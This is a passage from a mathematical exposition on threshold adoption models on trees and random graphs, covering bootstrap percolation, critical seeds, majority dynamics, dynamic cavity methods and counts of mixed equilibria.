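The same difference appears in the curve. When m = z − 1, R is h to the power z − 1, which bends upwards throughout. The curve therefore meets the diagonal at 1 and at no more than one other point, and as p rises, this other root increases until it merges with the root at 1. When m is between 2 and z − 2, the curve bends upwards at first and then flattens. Its slope at h = 1 is zero, so the root at 1 is stable for every p, and the smallest root can disappear only by merging with the middle one below 1. Biskup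 and Schonmann swap "convex" and "concave" in their remark on m = 1 and m = z − 1.

### Bootstrap percolation

Chalupa, Leath and Reich introduced bootstrap percolation on the Bethe lattice in 1979 to model a magnet with non-magnetic impurities. An atom with too few magnetic neighbours loses its magnetism, which can leave its neighbours with too few as well. The impurities correspond to the first adopters and the loss of magnetism to adoption. The 1979 paper already contained the recursion and the exact critical seed for m = 2.

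Balogh and colleagues gave a proof using the forts that block adoption. Each member of a fort has at least z − m + 1 neighbours inside it, so on a regular tree B fails to reach everyone exactly when the agents who start on A include a regular subtree of degree z − m + 1. With z = 4 and m = 2 the subtree has degree 3, and with m = z − 1 it is an infinite line.

An A-player, its children who start on A, their children who start on A, and so on form a random family tree. B is blocked if this tree contains a subtree in which every member has z − m children. That is impossible if the average number of children who start on A, (z − 1)(1 − p), is below z − m, so the critical seed is at most (m − 1)/(z − 1). The critical seed equals this bound when m = z − 1. For z = 4 and m = 2, the bound is 1/3, three times the true value, because an average of at least z − m A-playing children does not guarantee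 that every member of the subtree has that many.

On the infinite tree, B reaches everyone with probability one if the seed is above the critical value and with probability zero if it is below. At exactly the critical seed, the probability of full adoption is zero if m is between 2 and z − 2, but everyone adopts B if m = z − 1.

As p rises, B-players form infinite connected groups well before p is high enough for everyone to adopt. Biskup and Schonmann report that Fontes and Schonmann proved this happens at a separate, smaller critical value of p. For z = 3 and m = 2, we can find this value by following B-players outwards from one agent and counting how many more each leads to on average, allowing for the fact that either agent on a link can help the other adopt. The infinite groups appear at p = 1/8, when only 17 per cent of the population ends on B. For z = 4 and m = 2, the same method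 gives p of about 0.047 and a final share of about 6 per cent.

If B-players were scattered independently on the tree with z = 3, they would need to make up half the population before infinite connected groups of them appeared. Adoption connects them much sooner because each player who switches joins at least two neighbours who already play B. Between p = 1/8 and p = 1/2, this tree contains both infinite connected groups of B-players and infinite lines of A-players.

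### Trees with unequal degrees

On an irregular tree, the closest counterpart to z − 1 is the branching number, which measures how fast the tree grows per generation and equals z − 1 on the regular tree of degree z. Balogh and colleagues proved that if the branching number is below m, the critical seed is 1. Such a tree contains infinitely many forts of limited size, and unless p = 1, some of them will by chance contain no first adopters.

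When the branching number is m or more, trees with the same branching number can have different critical seeds. Balogh and colleagues compared the regular tree with z = 4, where everyone has three children, with a random tree where each agent has either two or four children with equal probability. Both have a branching number of 3, but at m = 2 the random tree has a critical seed of about 0.105 instead of 0.111. When h is small, the chance of finding two B-players among an agent's children is roughly proportional to the number of pairs of children. Each agent has three such pairs in the regular tree and either one or six in the random tree, for an average of 3.5.

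They asked how far irregularity could lower the critical seed at a given branching number. In *Bootstrap percolation on Galton-Watson trees*, Bollobás, Gunderson and colleagues (2013) proved that there is no positive lower limit. For any branching number of at least m and any positive p, they built a tree with bounded degrees on which a seed of p converts everyone.

Their tree alternates between two kinds of layer. In the first, agents have so many children that the critical seed is below p, and the layer is deep enough that, with probability at least one half, all the agents at its top adopt B. In the second, agents have few children, and the layer is long enough to bring the tree's branching number back down to the chosen value. In infinitely many layers of the first kind, all the agents at the top adopt B. Whenever this happens, everyone nearer the root adopts B too, since each of them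 has at least m children.

This depends on arranging the layers carefully. If each agent instead draws its number of children independently from the same distribution, as in the tree with two or four children, the average number of children does limit how small the critical seed can be. For an average of three children and m = 2, Bollobás and colleagues' bound shows that the critical seed is at least 0.0166. Another of their bounds for m = 2 also reflects the spread of the distribution, because it uses the average of ξ(ξ − 1), where ξ is the number of children. It gives 1/11, or about 0.091, for the tree with two or four children, and exactly 1/9 for the regular tree with z = 4.

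Bradonjić and Saniee studied trees in which the degree alternates from one generation to the next. Agents of each degree have their own h, and the equation for each h includes the other. If the degrees are four and five and m = 2, solving the two equations together gives a critical seed of about 0.074, which lies between the values for the regular trees of degree four (0.111) and degree five (0.051).

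They also point out that trees can give a bound for networks with loops. Deleting links until no loops remain, while keeping everyone connected, leaves a spanning tree. The tree's critical seed is an upper bound on the original network's, because restoring links can only help agents who need a fixed number m of adopting neighbours. If agents need a fixed share of their neighbours instead, the bound can fail, since an added link may raise m.

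### Common errors in the calculation

The easiest mistake is to use z in both equations. For z = 4 and m = 2, this gives the recursion for five neighbours, so the critical seed comes out at 0.051 and a seed of 10 per cent seems to convert everyone. A good test is the case m = z − 1, where the critical seed must be 1 − 1/(z − 1). For z = 3 and m = 2, the mistaken equation gives 1/9 instead of 1/2.

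The opposite mistake is to report h as the final share, which gives 0.167 instead of 0.219 at p = 0.10. A simulation reveals the mistake after one round, when the share on B for z = 4 should be 0.10 + 0.90 × P[Bin(4, 0.10) ≥ 2], or about 0.147. Counting only three neighbours gives 0.125.

A general root-finding routine may return the wrong root. At p = 0.10 the middle root, 1/3, would give a final share of 0.467. A single value of p may not reveal the error, but the middle root falls as p rises, so adding first adopters would appear to reduce the final share, which is impossible in a monotone process. If the routine returns h = 1, the result is full adoption even when p is zero. Iterating from h = p avoids both problems.

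Other errors come from differences in definitions between papers. Balogh and colleagues and Bollobás and colleagues write T₃ for the tree where everyone has three children and one parent. That makes four neighbours, so their critical seed of 1/9 for T₃ applies to z = 4. Balogh and colleagues also solve for the probability that a neighbour adopts given that it started on A, which is R here, rather than h. At p = 0.10, R is 0.074 and h is 0.167. In Amini and colleagues' model, agents switch only when the number of neighbours on B exceeds the threshold, so a threshold of 2 means m = 3. With four neighbours, misreading it as m = 2 changes the critical seed from 2/3 to 1/9.

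Near the critical seed, a correct program can give a wrong answer by stopping too early. Suppose it iterates the equation for z = 4 and m = 2 at p = 0.112 and stops once h changes by less than 0.001 in a round. It will stop near h = 0.24 and report a final share of about a third, although everyone eventually adopts. Tightening the tolerance reveals the error, because the changes level off at about 0.00075 per round and then grow again, whereas at a true fixed point they would keep shrinking towards zero.

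## What changes when agents can switch back

B needs a much larger random group of first adopters if they can return to A. Someone who tries file format B and finds only one of four colleagues using it will go back, leaving that colleague with one fewer neighbour who uses B. Switching back also makes the calculation harder on a tree, because neighbours influence each other in both directions, though it stays simple when influence runs only one way.

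### Networks with one-way influence

Suppose that each agent observes k others, plays B when at least r of them do, and has no influence on the agents it observes. Readers of technical blogs are roughly in this position. Let x(t) be the share on B after t rounds in which everyone revises at once. In a large random network of this kind, the agents who can affect a given agent within a few rounds almost always form a tree. The k observed agents therefore sit on separate branches and play B independently, each with probability x(t), so

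x(t + 1) = P[Bin(k, x(t)) ≥ r].

The starting share enters only as x(0), not in every later round as it does under permanent adoption.

Como and colleagues proved that when r is between 2 and k − 1, there are exactly three fixed points: 0, 1 and a value x* in between. The slope of the curve at x is

r · C(k, r) · xʳ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵏ⁻ʳ,

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r agents from k. The slope is zero at both ends, so the curve runs below the diagonal near 0 and above it near 1. It bends upwards until x = (r − 1)/(k − 1) and then flattens, and a curve with only one such change can cross the diagonal only once between the ends. At that crossing the slope is above one, which makes x* unstable. B dies out from any start below x* and takes over from any start above it. (With r = 1, B takes over from any positive start, and with r = k it dies out from any start below 1.)

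For k = 3 and r = 2, the equation is the one plotted earlier, 3x² − 2x³, and x* is 0.5. For k = 4 and r = 2, a fixed point satisfies

6x² − 8x³ + 3x⁴ = x.

Dividing out the roots at 0 and 1 leaves 3x² − 5x + 1 = 0, so x* = (5 − √13)/6, or about 0.232.

If adoption were permanent on the same one-way networks, the critical seed would be 0.111 for k = 3 and 0.051 for k = 4. Letting the first adopters reconsider makes the critical seed about four and a half times as large in both cases. The gap closes as agents observe more people, because if k grows while r/k stays fixed, both x* and the critical seed under permanent adoption approach r/k.

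Como and colleagues tested the recursion on random networks of 2,000 agents with k = 7 and r = 3, for which x* is about 0.256. In the simulations, B died out from a start of 0.246 and took over from 0.266, a difference of only 40 agents, and it took over at about the predicted speed. From 0.256, very slightly above the fixed point, the recursion climbs to 1 after a slow start, but half the simulations went to 1 and half to 0, at varying times. The recursion's slope at x* is about 2.1, so a chance surplus or shortage of B-players in the first round roughly doubles in the next. The fit improves with larger networks and with starts further from x*.

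### Why the recursion fails on a tree

The one-way recursion fails on a tree because, as noted earlier, an agent's past choices come back to it through its neighbours.

The effect of switching back appears within two rounds of the file-format example. With z = 4, m = 2 and each agent starting on B with probability 0.2, the share on B after one round is P[Bin(4, 0.2) ≥ 2], or 0.181, the same as with one-way influence.

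The second round differs. If an agent started on B, each of its neighbours needed only one more B-player among its other three neighbours, which has probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. If the agent started on A, the neighbour needed two out of three, which has probability 0.104. The agent now looks at four such neighbours. It plays B in round two with probability 0.669 if it started on B and 0.056 if it started on A. The overall share is

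0.2 × 0.669 + 0.8 × 0.056 = 0.179,

while the one-way recursion gives 0.152. B has hardly lost any ground since round one, because its first adopters won over some neighbours who then supported them in turn.

The long-run predictions differ even more. Since 0.2 is below 0.232, B's share falls to zero in the one-way recursion, but on the tree B survives forever. It survives on infinite lines of agents in which every second agent starts on B. The agents in between have two neighbours on B, so they play B in the next round. The original B-players then have two neighbours on B, so they play B in the round after that, whatever they did in the meantime, and the pattern repeats. A B-player has nine agents two links further out, so such lines exist somewhere in the tree whenever 9p is above one, where p is the starting share of B.

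### The dynamic cavity method

Kanoria and Montanari made the calculation exact by following agents' entire histories of choices. They call this the dynamic cavity method, after a physics method that removes one agent from a network, describes what surrounds the gap, and then puts the agent back.

Take an agent and fix in advance the entire sequence of strategies that its parent will play, u. Let F(a; u) be the probability that the agent then plays the sequence a. Each child stands in the same relation to the agent as the agent does to its parent, so the agent's history a serves as the fixed sequence for the children. Once we fix a, the children's branches no longer affect one another, and

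F(a; u) = P(a₀) · Σ F(c₁; a) · F(c₂; a) · … · F(c_{z−1}; a).

Here P(a₀) is the probability of the agent's starting strategy, and c₁ to c_{z−1} are the children's histories. The sum runs over every combination of those histories that, together with u, would lead the agent to play exactly a. The histories on the right are one round shorter than the one on the left, so we can compute the probabilities one round at a time. The first step of this recursion gives the probabilities 0.488 and 0.104 in the file-format example.

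F(a; u) differs from an ordinary conditional probability because u is imposed on the parent rather than observed. If we observed that a parent had played u, we would learn something about the agent, because the agent helped to cause it. Imposing u removes this feedback, and the recursion restores it by summing over what the children would do.

The calculations grow quickly because the number of possible histories doubles with every round. Kanoria and Montanari estimate that one of their calculations takes work of roughly 2 to the power z(T + 1), times a smaller factor, for z neighbours and T rounds. With seven neighbours and three rounds, the main factor is 2²⁸, or about 268 million. They used the symmetry between children to reduce the work, but it still grows exponentially.

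Behrens, Hudcová and Zdeborová (2023), in *Backtracking Dynamical Cavity Method*, avoid long histories by working backwards. They start from the states in which the process can end, either resting states or two-round cycles, and count the starting patterns that lead there within a few rounds. For majority rule on random regular graphs, the patterns found by going back only a few rounds are nearly as varied as the full set of starting patterns. The paper describes the question of which starting shares lead to consensus in this setting as previously open, although the process is easy to simulate.

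### How large a majority B needs at the start

The recursion works for any threshold m, but Kanoria and Montanari's results concern majority rule, in which q is one half. Each agent plays whatever most of its neighbours play, and a coin toss decides ties, which can occur only when z is even. B's lead is the share of agents starting on B minus the share starting on A. The consensus threshold is the smallest lead above which every agent ends on B with probability one. A lead of 0.58, for example, means that 79 per cent start on B.

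The table converts the leads into starting shares. The simulated values come from random regular graphs with up to 50,000 agents.

| Neighbours (z) | Lower bound | Simulated value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.7% | 79% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 52.7% | 83.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 50.0% | 88.7% |
| 7 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 80.0% |

With three neighbours and m = 2, a permanent seed of 50 per cent is enough for B to take over, but when everyone can reconsider, B needs 79 per cent. The rule is the same for both strategies, so A also needs 79 per cent. If B starts between 21 and 79 per cent, neither strategy takes over completely. But with one-way influence and k = 3, one strategy takes over from every start except exactly 50 per cent.

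The upper bounds come from bootstrap percolation, in which A spreads to any agent with at least half its neighbours on A. The resulting group contains everyone who could ever play A in the real process. If it consists only of finite clusters, A dies out, because an agent at the tip of a cluster has at most one neighbour inside it and switches to B for good. The cluster then shrinks from its tips until it disappears. The starting shares found earlier for infinite clusters, 1/8 and about 0.047, give the first two upper bounds in the table. Kanoria and Montanari calculated the other three, as leads of 0.670, 0.774 and 0.600.

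These bounds are far too high for larger degrees. Kanoria and Montanari proved that the consensus threshold falls faster than any inverse power of z. For example, the required lead is below 1/z¹⁰ when z is large enough.

The required starting lead shrinks this fast because each round amplifies the lead. Among an agent's z neighbours, chance alone produces an imbalance between the strategies of order √z, while a small lead θ shifts the expected imbalance by zθ. A small lead therefore grows by a factor of order √z per round. With 101 neighbours, the factor in the first round is about 8, so a start of 50.05 per cent on B becomes about 50.4 per cent. Even a lead as small as a fixed power of 1/z thus becomes large in a fixed number of rounds. Once the lead reaches about 1/√z, the strategy spreads to almost everyone in two more rounds.

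The threshold applies to random starting patterns. *Minority Takeover in Majority Dynamics* (2025) uses the backtracking method to look for specially arranged ones. It finds that on random regular graphs where each agent has at least four neighbours, some patterns with B in the minority lead to everyone playing B within three rounds. The calculation relies on an assumption from statistical physics about how the solutions are organised, but an algorithm also found such patterns.

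### Groups that hold out

The lower bounds in the table come from groups of A-players who keep one another on A. With z = 3, such a group can be an infinite line, since each player has two of its three neighbours on the line. For larger odd z, each member needs at least (z + 1)/2 neighbours inside the group.

Only every second generation of such a group has to play A at any one time, as with the alternating line of B-players. When each agent has three neighbours, an A-player has four agents two links further out, so alternating lines exist at the start if more than a quarter of agents play A. B therefore needs at least 75 per cent of agents at the start. More lines form as the process runs, and Kanoria and Montanari's bound after three rounds is 78.7 per cent, almost the simulated value.

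With five or seven neighbours, no such groups exist at the start if B has even a small lead. They form later, as agents with mostly A-playing neighbours join them. The method first gives a positive lower bound after one round for five neighbours and after two rounds for seven. For nine, the bound is still slightly negative after three rounds, so the method does not show whether the consensus threshold is positive.

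Trees of even degree behave differently because agents can face ties, which they settle by coin toss. In the simulations with four or six neighbours, any measurable lead was enough for consensus, perhaps because the coin tosses break up groups that would otherwise hold out. Kanoria and Montanari leave a proof of this open.

If agents with four neighbours instead keep their current strategy at a tie, an A-player with two neighbours on A stays on A, so an ordinary line of A-players never switches. As in the earlier calculation for m = z − 1, such lines exist when more than a third of agents start on A. B therefore needs an initial share of at least two thirds, rather than a bare majority, to take over. Benjamini, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs*, proved the corresponding result for large random graphs in which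 every agent has four neighbours. If each agent's starting strategy is decided by a fair coin toss, disagreement almost certainly lasts for ever.

In networks with many more links, the same start can lead to agreement. Benjamini, Chan and colleagues showed that if each pair of N agents is linked with probability at least a constant times 1/√N, everyone holds the initial majority's opinion after four rounds with probability at least 0.4. Goel and Sah describe an even stronger effect that Tran and Vu found in dense random networks, where a lead of a constant number of agents is likely to grow rapidly to consensus.

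### Revising one at a time

A finite network always settles when agents revise one at a time, because the game has a potential function. Lelarge's version of the game gives every link between two A-players the value q, every link between two B-players the value 1 − q, and every mismatched link zero. The sum of these values over all links, Φ, is a potential function because whenever one agent switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff.

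An agent with n neighbours on B gains n − qz by switching from A to B, and the network's other links keep their values. Since agents switch only when they gain, Φ rises with every switch. Φ can take only finitely many values on a finite network, so the switching must stop at a Nash equilibrium.

The potential also limits the number of switches. In the file-format example, with z = 4 and q = 0.4, a switch to B raises Φ by at least 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, and a switch back to A raises it by at least 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. A network of N agents has 2N links, each contributing at most 0.6, so Φ cannot exceed 1.2N. Since every switch raises Φ by at least 0.4, there can be at most 3N switches, or three per agent on average, whatever the starting state and the order in which agents revise.

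This guarantee is weaker when agents break ties by tossing a coin, because an agent with two neighbours settled on each strategy can keep switching forever without changing Φ.

Agents can settle without all agreeing on one strategy. Kanoria and Montanari cite Howard's work on the tree where each agent has three neighbours and revises at random times under majority rule. When the two strategies start out equally common, infinite chains of agents on each strategy form with probability one, and both last forever. The disagreement found with three neighbours therefore does not depend on agents revising simultaneously.

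### Revising all at once

The potential argument fails if neighbours move together. Two mismatched neighbours may each switch to match the other, and end up mismatched again.

*On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* turns simultaneous revision into a sequential process. It replaces every agent with two copies, a left one and a right one, and links each left copy to the right copies of that agent's neighbours. The left copies start with the strategies of round 0 and the right copies with those of round 1. When all the left copies revise, they take on the strategies of round 2. When the right copies revise next, they take on those of round 3, and so on.

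No two left copies are linked, so revising them together has the same effect as revising them one at a time. The potential on the doubled network therefore rises until no copy changes strategy. From then on, the left copies hold the strategies of every even round and the right copies those of every odd round. Every finite network therefore ends in a resting state or a two-round cycle, which is the period-two theorem of Goles and Olivos.

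When the original network is a tree, the doubled network splits into two separate trees, and the process on each is independent of the other. One process covers even generations at even rounds and odd generations at odd rounds, and the other covers the remaining combinations. If B takes over in one and A in the other, every agent alternates between A and B forever.

A random start gives both processes the same chances, but an agent can still end up with B in one and A in the other. On a tree with odd z and a fair-coin start, an agent's eventual strategy in even rounds is independent of its eventual strategy in odd rounds, and each is B with probability one half. Half the agents therefore end up switching every round forever. This constant switching would disappear if agents revised their strategies at different times.

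Kanoria and Montanari's calculations show the same separation in the early rounds. When each agent has very many neighbours and the two strategies start evenly split, an agent's choices in rounds 0 and 1 are uncorrelated. But it plays the same strategy in rounds 0 and 2 with probability 0.79, and in rounds 1 and 3 with probability 0.88.

The period-two theorem does not automatically extend to infinite trees, where the total potential is infinite. With z = 3 and majority rule, if everyone in the same generation starts on the same strategy, an agent's two children outvote its parent. Each generation therefore adopts the strategy of the generation below it, and the whole pattern moves one step towards the root per round. If generations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on start on B and all others on A, the root plays B in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and never settles into a cycle.

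Patterns like this have probability zero when agents' starting opinions are random and independent. Benjamini, Chan and colleagues proved that, from such a start on an infinite regular tree, every agent settles into a cycle of at most two rounds with probability one. They replace the total potential with an average per agent, the expected number of neighbours whose present opinion differs from the agent's next one. This average falls whenever agents choose a different opinion from the one they held two rounds earlier. An agent therefore does so at most 2z times on average, or six when z = 3.

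Lelarge gives an example in which B takes over under permanent adoption but only oscillates when the first adopter can switch back. With q = 1/3, an agent with two neighbours adopts B after one of them does, while an agent with three needs two. A single agent starts on B and has two neighbours, who have two neighbours each. They adopt B in the next round, but the first agent returns to A because it had no neighbour on B. One round later, the first agent switches to B again and its two neighbours return to A, and this cycle repeats forever. If adoption is permanent, all three stay on B and the whole network follows.

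In the permanent version, the next agent to adopt must be linked to both the first player and at least one of the two neighbours, because if the first player or the neighbours alone were enough, that agent would also have switched during the oscillation. These links form a triangle, so this particular failure requires a loop in the network.

### How long the process takes to settle

*On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* proves that when agents revise simultaneously, the process settles in this way within a number of rounds proportional to the square of the population, and within n rounds on a tree of n agents. For majority rule on trees where every agent has an odd number of neighbours, Benjamini, Zakharov and Zhukovskii (2025) found the exact worst-case time in *Majority dynamics on finite trees*, and it is usually far shorter.

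An agent can choose a different strategy from the one it used two rounds earlier only if a neighbour made the same change one round before. That neighbour's change required an earlier change by another agent, and tracing these changes back gives a path through the tree that never doubles back. The later a change happens, the longer this path must be, and no path in a finite tree is longer than the tree's diameter, D, the greatest number of links between any two agents.

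Agents next to the leaves shorten the path further. With z = 3, an agent in the second-to-last generation has two leaves among its three neighbours. The leaves copy it, and because they are a majority of its neighbours, it repeats one round later what it did two rounds before. These agents and their leaves make up about three quarters of a large finite tree, and all of them are in a two-round cycle from the first round on, so changes can travel only through the remaining quarter.

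If all leaves of a tree are equally far from the root and all other agents have the same odd degree, the tree takes exactly D − 3 rounds to settle in the worst case, where D is its diameter. The tree described earlier, with z = 3, ten generations and 3,070 agents, has a diameter of 20, so it settles within 17 rounds from any start. Benjamini, Zakharov and Zhukovskii cite an older bound that holds for every network and would allow 1,534 rounds here.

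If a fair coin flip decides each agent's starting strategy, the same kind of tree with z = 3 almost certainly takes between D/4 and D/3 rounds when D is large. The time still grows in proportion to the diameter because a large tree has so many paths that a change can travel far along at least one. Most agents settle much sooner. On the infinite tree with z = 3, an agent has its starting strategy in every even round with probability above one half. For higher odd degrees, the three authors could prove only that the typical time is at least of order √D.

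Random regular graphs have no leaves to fix the outcome, and a strategy with a large enough majority can spread to everyone quickly. *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks* (Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz, 2012) proves that a sufficient initial lead produces unanimity on expander graphs, which are networks where every group is well connected to the rest. It also notes that a small cohesive group can hold out against the majority on other networks.

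*Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics* (2019) reports a more precise theorem by Zehmakan. If the initial lead is at least 4λ/z, where λ measures how far the network falls short of perfect mixing, everyone agrees after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the population. For a large random regular graph, λ is about 2√(z − 1), so the required lead is below 100 per cent only when agents have more than about 62 neighbours. With 100 neighbours, the theorem requires about 90 per cent of agents to start on B. In Kanoria and Montanari's simulations, however, 50.5 per cent was enough with only seven neighbours.

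## How many mixed equilibria exist and which are reached

If m is between 2 and z − 1, a regular tree has equilibria in which both strategies survive, such as one with a frozen boundary between the tree's two halves. These equilibria are called mixed because the population is mixed; each agent still plays a single strategy. On a large random regular graph, the number of mixed equilibria grows exponentially with the population, but best response from a random start can still end with everyone on B.

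A state is an equilibrium exactly when every B-player has at least m neighbours on B and every A-player has at most m − 1 such neighbours. An A-player therefore has at least z − m + 1 neighbours on A. With z = 3 and m = 2, this means that no agent has more than one neighbour on the other strategy.

### Counting equilibria by passing messages

The infinite tree has infinitely many mixed equilibria, so counting them makes more sense on a random regular graph of N agents. If their number grows like e^(sN), the growth rate s is their entropy. It is at most ln 2, about 0.693, because there are only 2^N ways to assign the two strategies to the agents.

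Dall'Asta counts equilibria with the cavity method, the same idea of removing an agent and describing what surrounds the gap that Kanoria and Montanari used for histories of choices. We cut a link and count the ways of filling in the branch behind it so that everyone in the branch passes the local test. Whether the agent at the top of the branch passes depends on its parent's strategy as well as its own and its children's. The count must therefore record the choices at both ends of the link, which gives four numbers per link. Physicists call these numbers messages. (The edge probability h needed only one number because the parent was always on A.)

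Let W(x, y) be the relative number of ways to fill in a branch when the agent at the top plays x and its parent plays y. With z = 3 and m = 2, an agent on A can have one child on B if its parent is on A, and none if its parent is on B. So

W(A, A) ∝ W(A, A)² + 2 · W(A, A) · W(B, A),

W(A, B) ∝ W(A, A)².

Swapping A and B gives the other two equations. If the strategies are equally common, the solution is W(A, A) = W(B, B) = 2 and W(A, B) = W(B, A) = 1. The right-hand sides are then 8 and 4, which have the same two-to-one ratio.

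To count equilibria for the whole network, we put an agent back among its three neighbours. If it plays A, at most one neighbour can play B, which gives 2³ + 3 × 2² × 1 = 20. Playing B gives another 20, for a total of 40 per agent. Multiplying over all agents counts each link twice, so we divide by a factor for each link, which is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 10. There are 1.5 links per agent, so the number of equilibria grows like

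(40/10^1.5)^N ≈ 1.265^N,

and the entropy is ln 1.265, or 0.235. For 100 agents this is roughly 10¹⁰ equilibria among 10³⁰ possible states. Equilibria are therefore extremely numerous, but a state picked at random is almost never one of them.

To count only the equilibria with a given share of B-players, Dall'Asta multiplies the weight of each equilibrium by e^ε for every B-player in it. Larger values of ε favour equilibria with more B-players, so varying ε gives the entropy at different shares.

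Physicists had used similar methods for magnets. There, the counterpart of an equilibrium is a state where flipping any one atom never lowers the energy. *Metastable configurations of spin models on random graphs* calculates the entropy of such states. At the lowest energy, all the atoms in a connected cluster point the same way, so the entropy is ln 2 times the number of clusters per atom.

The cavity calculation is not a proof, because it assumes that the network around each agent is a tree whose branches are independent once we fix the choices at the cut. Long loops in a finite network could break this independence. When everyone has the same threshold, the equations also give the average number of equilibria over all random regular graphs. Dall'Asta takes this average to be correct for typical graphs in this case, although in general a few unusual graphs with very many equilibria can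 make an average misleadingly high.

### Three neighbours and four neighbours

Dall'Asta compares z = 3 at a relative threshold of 0.4 with z = 4 at 0.35, both of which give m = 2. Solving the equations for both cases gives the following entropies.

| Share on B | Entropy, z = 3 | Entropy, z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.16 | no equilibria |
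| 90% | 0.07 | no equilibria |

With three neighbours, there are equilibria at every share from 0 to 1, and they are most numerous at one half. Dall'Asta finds that some equilibria differ from a typical one in only a small share of agents, and that others differ from it by every larger share over a continuous range.

With four neighbours, equilibria are most numerous when about 28 per cent of agents play B, where their number grows like 1.2^N. The entropy falls to zero at a share of about 67 per cent. Between that share and full adoption there are no equilibria. Dall'Asta searched finite graphs for equilibria in this range and found none.

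The existence of the gap is more certain than its exact edge. Dall'Asta reports strong correlations between agents near the point where the entropy vanishes, and suggests that a more elaborate version of the method may be needed there. Inside the gap, the average number of equilibria tends to zero as the graph grows. An average can be higher than the typical number, but it could not tend to zero if most graphs had equilibria there. The evidence for the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact counts outside it.

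The gap has the same cause as the jump in the final share when first adopters are scattered at random. With z = 3 and m = 2, A can survive along lines of players, which close into long loops on a finite graph. These lines can be arbitrarily rare, so there are equilibria with B's share arbitrarily close to 1. With z = 4 and m = 2, each A-player needs three neighbours playing A, and a group this densely connected cannot be a very small share of a random graph.

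However, B's share can jump before it reaches the edge of the gap. With a permanent random seed and z = 4, it jumps from 34 per cent, far below the edge at 67 per cent. Equilibria between these two shares exist, but adding first adopters at random does not lead to them.

### The lowest and highest equilibria

The game is supermodular, meaning that more adoption by others always favours adoption. One equilibrium is lower than another if everyone who plays B in the first also plays B in the second. Two equilibria can't be compared if each has B-players that the other lacks. But there is always a lowest equilibrium, below all the others, and a highest one, above them all. When all players have the same threshold, between 0 and 1, everyone plays A in the lowest equilibrium and B in the highest.

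Any two equilibria also have a highest equilibrium below both and a lowest one above both, so the set of equilibria is a lattice. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, shows how to construct these. The construction for the lower one starts with B only where both original equilibria have it, and lets agents switch from B to A until nobody wants to. The construction for the upper one starts with B wherever either original equilibrium has it, and lets agents switch only from A to B.

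Neary's example is a tree of six people with a relative threshold of 0.6. A hub has one direct contact and two arms, left and right, each with an inner and an outer person. The hub adopts B if at least two of its three neighbours do. The inner person in each arm adopts B only if both neighbours do, and everyone with a single neighbour copies that neighbour.

This game has four equilibria. Everyone plays A in one and everyone plays B in another. The other two are mixed. The hub and its direct contact play B in both, joined by the right arm in one and the left arm in the other. These two equilibria are not comparable, because each has B players that the other lacks. If only the hub and its contact start on B, the hub has only one neighbour on B and returns to A, and then its contact does too. The highest equilibrium below both mixed ones is therefore everyone on A, and the lowest above both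 is everyone on B.

Neary also proves which equilibria can be reached from a given start when agents play best responses one at a time. They reach the lowest of these if everyone who wants to leave B does so before anyone switches to B, and the highest if everyone who wants to switch to B does so before anyone leaves it.

Suppose that in the six-person tree the hub, the right arm and the inner person on the left start on B, while the direct contact and the outer person on the left start on A. The whole range from everyone on A to everyone on B is then open, and the result depends on who revises first:

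- If the outer person on the left moves first, they adopt B, and full adoption is certain.
- If the direct contact moves first, they adopt B, and a complete return to A is no longer possible.
- If the inner person on the left moves first, they return to A, and full adoption is no longer possible.

A revision can narrow the range between the lowest and highest reachable equilibria, but cannot widen it. An equilibrium within the range may still be unreachable. From this start, no order of revision leads to the equilibrium with the left arm on B and the right arm on A. The right arm would return to A only after the hub did, and the hub would return only while its direct contact was still on A. Once the hub and its contact are both on A, they stay there, because the contact copies the hub and the hub cannot regain two neighbours on B without the right arm.

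We can apply Neary's theorem to a large random regular graph with z = 4 and m = 2, where each agent starts on B with probability p. If switches to B come first, the process is the same as permanent adoption, and B almost certainly reaches everyone when p is above 1/9. If switches to A come first, small clusters of B-players shrink from their tips inward, and clusters large enough to survive exist only if an agent's average number of children on B, 3p, is above one. So for any p between 1/9 and 1/3, one order of revision leads to full adoption and another leaves almost nobody on B.

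Finding every equilibrium is harder than finding the lowest and highest ones. Dall'Asta describes an algorithm by Federico Echenique that starts from the lowest equilibrium, forces one agent at a time to adopt B, lets adoption spread until it stops, and repeats this from each new equilibrium it finds. The algorithm works on small networks, but no method can list all equilibria quickly when their number grows exponentially with the population.

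### Which equilibria best response reaches

Dall'Asta simulated best response with agents revising in random order on random regular graphs of 50,000 agents, with z = 4 and a relative threshold of 0.35. When a small, randomly chosen share of agents starts with B, the process stops at an equilibrium with few B-players, and their final share rises smoothly with the starting share. Above a critical starting share, B takes over completely. The critical share cannot be below 1/9, because best response never produces more B-players than permanent adoption from the same start.

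Dall'Asta calculated the smallest number of agents who would have to change strategy to turn a random starting pattern into an equilibrium, and found that it is a positive share of the population unless almost everyone starts on A. So a large number of agents must switch even when B does not take over.

The approximate master equation predicts the simulated shares well. It tracks how many A-players and B-players have zero, one, two or more neighbours on B, and assumes that the neighbours of all agents on the same strategy switch at the same average rate. It can therefore be solved much like the earlier recursions, but it does not explain why the process stops at one equilibrium rather than another.

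The jump seems to coincide with a change in the count of equilibria. Increasing ε gives more weight to equilibria with many B-players, so the typical mixed equilibrium has a larger share of players on B. Eventually full adoption, a single state but the one with the most B-players, outweighs all the mixed equilibria together, which physicists then call thermodynamically unstable. For every set of parameters Dall'Asta tried, best response jumped to full adoption at about the share where this instability occurs.

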